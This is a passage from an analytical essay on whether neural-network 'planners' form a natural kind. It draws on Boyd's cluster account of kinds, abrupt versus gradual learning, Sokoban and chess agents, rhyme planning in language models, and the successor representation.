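Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, defends a looser account, in which a kind can be a cluster of properties that often occur together, along with the mechanisms that keep them together. Boyd's main example is a biological species. Tigers resemble one another imperfectly in anatomy, physiology and behaviour, and interbreeding helps maintain the resemblance by spreading genes through the population. A tiger can lack almost any one of the typical properties and still be a tiger.

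Such a kind can have vague boundaries. New species arise through intermediate populations, so evolutionary theory predicts cases that don't clearly belong to either the old species or the new one. Boyd argues that a sharper definition would be misleading, because it would hide the variation that evolution depends on.

Boyd was replying to the philosopher Ian Hacking, who thought that people, not nature, group things by loose resemblance. Boyd answered that causes hold a species' properties together, whatever people call the species. This is also why such categories are useful. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Natural Kinds* contrasts "dog" and "hurricane" with "round and green things". We can predict a great deal about something from knowing that it is a dog, but nothing further from knowing that it is round and green.

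For planners to be a kind in Boyd's sense, networks that plan should tend to have other properties that the rest lack, and some mechanism should explain why. Planners could still be a kind even if a few networks were impossible to classify.

### The best case for relevance

A network that is only getting better at what it already does will usually pass through intermediate levels of performance. If it goes from guessing to near perfection within a few updates, as small transformers did on three-step star graphs, it has probably started to do something new. A smooth rise fits better with a network doing more of what it already does. For instance, the Sokoban network's plans get longer with more ticks because it repeats one rule more often.

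Barez and colleagues describe a stronger version of this argument that combines three signs: an abrupt change during training, an abrupt change across model sizes, and final solutions that fall into distinct groups across random seeds. A structure that shows all three is a strong candidate for a discrete, specialised mechanism. Lookahead on star graphs shows the first and third. Accuracy jumps during training, and some runs solve the task while others with the same settings never do. But larger networks trained from scratch did no better, so there is no evidence of an abrupt change across model sizes.

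We can express the value of a jump as a change in odds. Let K be the hypothesis that an ability depends on a distinct new mechanism, and C the hypothesis that it lies on a continuum with what the network did before. After a jump J,

P(K | J) / P(C | J) = [P(K) / P(C)] × [P(J | K) / P(J | C)]

Suppose that 70% of abilities with a distinct mechanism appear abruptly, and that 50% of other abilities also do so because of all-or-nothing scoring or widely spaced checkpoints. A jump then multiplies the odds in favour of K by 1.4, and a smooth curve multiplies them by 0.6. If better measurements reduced the 50% to 10%, a jump would multiply the odds by 7 and a smooth curve would cut them to a third. The percentages are invented, but they show how much the evidence a jump provides for K can depend on a study's measurements.

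Networks with a new mechanism form a distinct kind only if the mechanism brings other properties with it, so even strong evidence for the mechanism is not enough to establish a kind. Language models, for example, abruptly learn to continue repeated sequences, but nobody divides them into two kinds for that reason.

### Four combinations

Abrupt and gradual changes can each occur between different kinds of state or along a continuum.

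| | Between distinct kinds | Along a continuum |
|---|---|---|
| **Abrupt** | A neptunium nucleus decays into plutonium | A dam release raises a river by two metres in minutes |
| **Gradual** | A lake freezes over several weeks | A lake warms by ten degrees over a spring |

Neptunium has 93 protons and plutonium has 94. When a nucleus of neptunium-239 decays, one of its neutrons emits an electron and becomes a proton, so the nucleus changes from one element to the other with no stage in between. People have this case in mind when they treat an abrupt change as evidence of a difference in kind.

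The river also changes quickly, but it passes through every height on the way, and a high river is the same kind of thing as a low one. Similarly, AlphaZero's network shifted to its most likely first move within about 1% of training, although the probability of a move is continuous. A score can jump even when nothing else changes quickly, as happened with the ten-step puzzles.

The warming lake is the simplest case, in which a smooth change really is more of the same.

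The freezing lake is the misleading example, because it freezes gradually even though ice and water are distinct phases. The proportion of ice passes through every value between 0% and 100%, and the lake is partly frozen for weeks. But the molecules form a regular lattice in ice and not in water, and a half-frozen lake contains some of each rather than a substance halfway between them.

Gradual change from one kind to another can take two forms. A half-frozen lake is part ice and part water, but as a new species evolves, the intermediate populations consist of intermediate organisms, not a mix of the old species and the new. Planning could be a distinct kind even if it emerged gradually in either way. For example, Qwen-3-8B's partial success in choosing "an" could come from full plans in some sentences or weak plans in all of them.

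### How a network changes and what it can become

A learning curve describes one route from one state to another, and different routes between the same two states can have different shapes. Whether planners are a kind depends instead on how the possible states are organised.

Water illustrates this too. At normal pressure it boils at 100 °C, and its density suddenly falls by a factor of more than a thousand. But someone could compress the water to more than 218 times atmospheric pressure, heat it beyond 374 °C, then return it to normal pressure and let it cool to just above 100 °C. This would produce the same steam without boiling, and the density would change smoothly throughout. Since both routes have the same start and end, the jump must depend partly on the route.

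Changes to the training setup can also affect whether or when a network improves abruptly. Barez and colleagues report that researchers can induce or eliminate grokking by changing the size of a network's initial weights. They also describe a 2022 experiment by Olsson and colleagues on copying from earlier text. Such copying normally takes attention heads in two layers, one to record which token came before each token and another to use that record. Olsson and colleagues built the recording step into the attention calculation. One-layer models then learned to benefit from earlier text, which they otherwise never do, and deeper models made their sudden improvement earlier in training because they had one less step to learn.

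Zhao and colleagues provide the clearest demonstration. Their networks split into a successful and an unsuccessful group on a counting task, as they did on addition. They plotted performance against size for each random seed, and one seed produced a sharp jump while another produced an almost straight line. A curve jumps when the network at one size falls into the unsuccessful group and the network at the next size falls into the successful one. It looks smooth when the networks at every size fall into the same group and that group improves slowly. Either curve alone would mislead a researcher, because the split is visible only across many networks.

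Results from a population of models can also be misleading, because the models may split into groups only under some conditions. Zhao and colleagues partly retrained small language models on news mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most models scored near zero. At 10%, the models split into two groups, and a statistical test found that the split was very unlikely to be due to chance. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around the level of random guessing or better. A researcher who tried only the 10% mixture might have concluded that there were two kinds of model, when the main difference was whether a model had learned to answer in the required format.

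Researchers can also compare two finished networks directly by blending their weights in varying proportions. If the error rises sharply for the blends, the networks may work by different mechanisms. But Barez and colleagues warn that the absence of a sharp rise doesn't guarantee that the mechanisms are the same.

### Properties that should occur together

If planners are a kind, at least four properties should tend to occur in the same networks:

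- plan representations that influence what the network does
- better performance with extra computation
- transfer to problems deeper than those in training
- appropriate changes of plan when the goal changes

Suppose each of the four properties occurs in half of all networks. If the properties are independent, all 16 combinations are equally common, and only 2 networks in 16 have all four properties or none. If planners are a sharply defined kind, nearly every network has all four or none. If they are a vaguer kind, the share of networks with all four or none would fall between these two values, which is still more than chance would explain.

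Better-trained networks tend to do better at everything, so a simple count would not be enough. Researchers would need to compare networks that solve equally many ordinary puzzles, some with causal plan representations and some without. If those with plan representations also do better on deeper puzzles, the representations predict something that skill alone doesn't. Researchers could then damage the mechanism that builds the plans. If it is the common cause, all four properties should weaken together, while unrelated skills, such as recognising a box stuck in a corner, should remain intact.

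Bush and colleagues come closest to this with an experiment on 200 Sokoban corridor levels that the agent can solve only with extra thinking time. They added the vector for "the agent will step here" at the entrance to the corridor, without giving the agent any extra time. Given this piece of the plan, it solved levels it would otherwise have failed.

So an inserted plan can replace extra thinking time, which suggests that the time helps by improving the plan. This is better evidence that the two properties are connected than their both appearing early in training. The effect depended on the layer. In the second layer, the vector for the agent's step worked well, but a vector for pushing the box out of the way did no better than a random one. In the third layer, the box vector was much more successful. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between the agent's route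 and the planned pushes at or just after the second layer, then corrects the pushes.

Other findings also cluster:

- In the Sokoban agent, plan representations and gains from thinking time arose together during training.
- The same agent builds connected plans on levels with five or six boxes, though it trained with four.
- Sokoban networks with different random seeds developed similar rules for extending routes.
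- One attention head in Leela's network carries information back from future moves at several distances.
- Language models that learned a strategy on five-step star graphs could apply it to somewhat deeper ones.

But many come apart:

- A single-layer Sokoban agent had plan representations but solved only 0.8% more levels with extra time.
- A ResNet formed Sokoban plans but gained nothing from waiting.
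- A transformer that could search graphs 12 steps deep failed beyond 14.
- Leela's network looked ahead in "forgotten puzzles" and still chose the wrong move.
- Qwen-3-14B planned for "an accountant" but mostly improvised its rhymes.
- Forward planning developed faster than backward planning in the Qwen-3 models.
- Llama-3.1-70B encoded the rhyme at the line break but didn't use it there.

Much of the evidence for clustering comes from networks of one design playing one game, Sokoban. Most of the separations appear when researchers compare different designs, tasks or measures. We should expect roughly this pattern if Sokoban networks of this design form a kind but planners in general don't.

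Some separations are weaker evidence than others against planning being a single kind. The ResNet keeps no memory between moves, so it could not have benefited from waiting, however well it planned. On Boyd's account, members of a kind can lack a typical property when part of the usual mechanism is missing. Qwen-3-14B is harder to explain this way, because the same weights produced planning in one task and improvisation in another. If the model had a general planning mechanism, something must have kept it from working on couplets. Hanna and Ameisen's explanation is that the model learns a separate solution for each task, which leaves little role for a general mechanism.

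The last property on the list, sensitivity to changed goals, has hardly been studied in game-playing networks. The Sokoban agent always has to put boxes on targets, and Leela's network always has to win. Bush and colleagues removed the player from the board and found that the network still planned routes from boxes to targets, although it sometimes lost a finished plan many steps later. This shows that the network can plan routes without a player to carry them out, but the goal hadn't changed. Retraining a chess network on helpmates, as p.b. suggested, would be closer to a test of changed goals.

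### Whether separate dimensions refute a kind

The depth, reliability, generality and causal use of planning can vary separately. One network might plan six steps ahead and get 60% of its lines right, while another plans three steps ahead and is almost never wrong. There is no fact about which is more of a planner, so networks can't all be ranked on a single scale from non-planners to perfect planners.

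These differences don't rule out a kind, because members of a kind can differ along any number of dimensions as long as a common mechanism explains what they share. Tigers vary in weight, age and temper, and a heavy tiger needn't be old or bad-tempered. Planning depth can also vary continuously within a kind. Two Sokoban networks could use the same rule for extending routes, even if one keeps the route active for 15 squares and the other for 25.

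A category is less likely to be a kind if knowing that things belong to it doesn't help predict their other properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives John Stuart Mill's example of white things, which share a natural property but have little else in common. If plan representations didn't help us predict a network's other abilities, "planner" would be a similarly accurate but uninformative category.

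Planning in neural networks could also turn out to be like jade, which people long treated as one mineral. The name covers two minerals that look much alike but have different chemical compositions, and those two, rather than jade, are good candidates for kinds. The Sokoban network extends routes from square to square, Saparov and colleagues' transformers merge sets of reachable nodes, and Claude 3.5 Haiku activates a feature for the last word of a line. All three use information about the future to produce their present output, but a discovery about one may not apply to the others.

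### A well-defined intermediate between habit and planning

Researchers in reinforcement learning and neuroscience have long contrasted habit with planning. A learner that relies on habit stores how good each situation has turned out to be, while one that plans uses a model of its surroundings to work out what would happen next. In 1993, Peter Dayan described an intermediate method called the successor representation.

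For every state s, the learner stores how often it can expect to visit each state s′ from then on, with later visits counting for less:

M(s, s′) = expected value of Σ γ^t × 1(s_t = s′), starting from s

The term 1(s_t = s′) equals 1 if the learner is in state s′ after t steps and 0 otherwise. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later visits lose weight. The value of a state is then

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

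where R(s′) is the reward in state s′ and the sum runs over all states.

The learner can build M from experience by adjusting its expectations for each state towards those for the state that follows. It never has to imagine a sequence of moves to make a decision. But M still contains information about the future, and because the learner stores the rewards separately, it can respond to a new reward immediately.

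In 2017, Momennejad and colleagues tested whether people use such a representation. Participants learned that state 1 led to 3 and then to 5, which had a large reward, while state 2 led to 4 and then to 6, which had a small one. They learned to prefer state 1. They then started from states 3 and 4, without seeing 1 or 2 again. In one condition, the researchers swapped the rewards in 5 and 6. In another, they swapped the connections, so that 3 led to 6 and 4 led to 5. Both changes made state 2 the better starting point.

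| Method | After the rewards change places | After the connections change places |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Still prefers 1 | Still prefers 1 |
| Successor representation | Switches to 2 | Still prefers 1 |
| Planning with a model | Switches to 2 | Switches to 2 |

Suppose the rewards are 10 and 1, and γ is 1. At first, V(1) = M(1, 5) × R(5) = 1 × 10 = 10. When the rewards swap places, R(5) falls to 1, so V(1) immediately falls to 1. When the connections change instead, the learner updates its expectations for states 3 and 4. But M(1, 5) stays at 1 because the learner hasn't passed through state 1 again, so V(1) wrongly stays at 10.

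People changed their preferences in both conditions, but more when the rewards had changed. Habit, pure planning and a successor representation each fail to predict this pattern on their own, so Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people probably combine a successor representation with some form of planning.

This is a problem for anyone who divides all decision-making into planning and habit, but it doesn't straightforwardly support the spectrum view. A successor representation succeeds after one type of change and fails after the other, as its structure predicts, whereas a weak planner would make somewhat more mistakes everywhere. It therefore looks more like a third kind than a point between planning and habit. People's intermediate behaviour could come from a mixture of distinct methods.

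The horizon of the successor representation can also vary continuously. It is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 2 steps when γ is 0.5, 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. Lengthening the horizon gradually would not turn the representation into planning.

A network could use something like a successor representation instead of planning, and a probe might not reveal the difference, because a successor representation also contains information about where an agent will go, which is what Bush and colleagues' probes decoded. Changing the surroundings is a better test. Bush and colleagues added a wall across the agent's planned route in Sokoban levels, after its first move or so. In the examples they show, the agent formed a new route over the next few moves. An agent relying only on expectations learned from the original route would have kept expecting to follow it through the wall.

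The test isn't conclusive, because every Sokoban level is new to the agent and it can see the whole board, so it must compute its expectations afresh either way. The agent also responded unevenly when a wall disappeared and opened a shortcut. Bush and colleagues suspect that it treats some routes as complete and stops looking for better ones, which would mean that its planning is limited, not absent. A network that has learned one fixed layout would allow a cleaner test, since it could answer from stored expectations. Roy and Saparov's transformers, which learned which nodes of a single graph connect, come closer to this.

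### What each side can still say

Someone who favours the spectrum view can object that Boyd's account makes kinds too easy to defend. If no single property is necessary and boundaries can be vague, every exception can be counted as an imperfect member. Appealing to a common mechanism doesn't fully solve this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carl Craver argues that deciding whether two mechanisms are of the same kind, or where one ends and another begins, partly depends on convention. The Sokoban network and the star-graph transformers both work back from a goal, but they have little in common at the level of weights and attention patterns. Whether they share a mechanism depends on how detailed the description is, and no fact about the networks determines the right level of detail.

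This is a serious objection to the claim that planners form a general kind. It is weaker against narrower, testable claims, such as the prediction that damaging the route-extending kernels will also remove the benefit of thinking time.

Defenders of kinds can reply that a spectrum of possible algorithms doesn't imply a spectrum of actual networks. Jenner's list of ever more general chess patterns shows that intermediate designs are conceivable. Animals halfway between a cat and a dog are conceivable too, but cats and dogs are still useful categories because no population of such animals exists. If training nearly always produces networks near one of a few solutions, those solutions can be kinds, however many designs could lie between them. The two groups in Zhao and colleagues' counting experiment are an example of such gaps. But that experiment didn't test planning, and nobody has trained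 hundreds of chess or Sokoban networks to see whether their planning abilities also fall into groups.

A third position is that the right category depends on the purpose. The philosopher John Dupré holds that the world contains many real divisions that cut across one another. He thinks that none of them is the single correct one and that people use different ones depending on their interests. Botanists have classed garlic and onions with lilies, while cooks and gardeners group these plants differently.

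This view explains why two definitions of planning in networks can differ without either being wrong. Someone who monitors a language model's written reasoning cares most about latent planning depth, which is a matter of degree. Someone who wants to know whether a network could pursue an objective of its own may care more about whether it searches over options and scores them, as in Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer. A network could have high latent planning depth without being an optimizer in this sense.

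Critics answer that such tolerance gives up on natural kinds. The philosopher Anjan Chakravartty argues that the more liberal accounts end up as conventionalism, the view that people create the categories. Boyd allows for a middle position, in which the definition of a gene should contain very little convention and the definition of a fish fork a great deal. Being legally married in New York falls in between, because it depends both on consent, which is a real psychological state, and on arbitrary rules about who may perform the ceremony. "Planner" may be a mixed category too. Researchers have to choose how many steps a network must look ahead, and how reliably, before they call it a planner, but they can't choose whether its plan representations change its moves or whether networks with such representations cope better with deeper problems.
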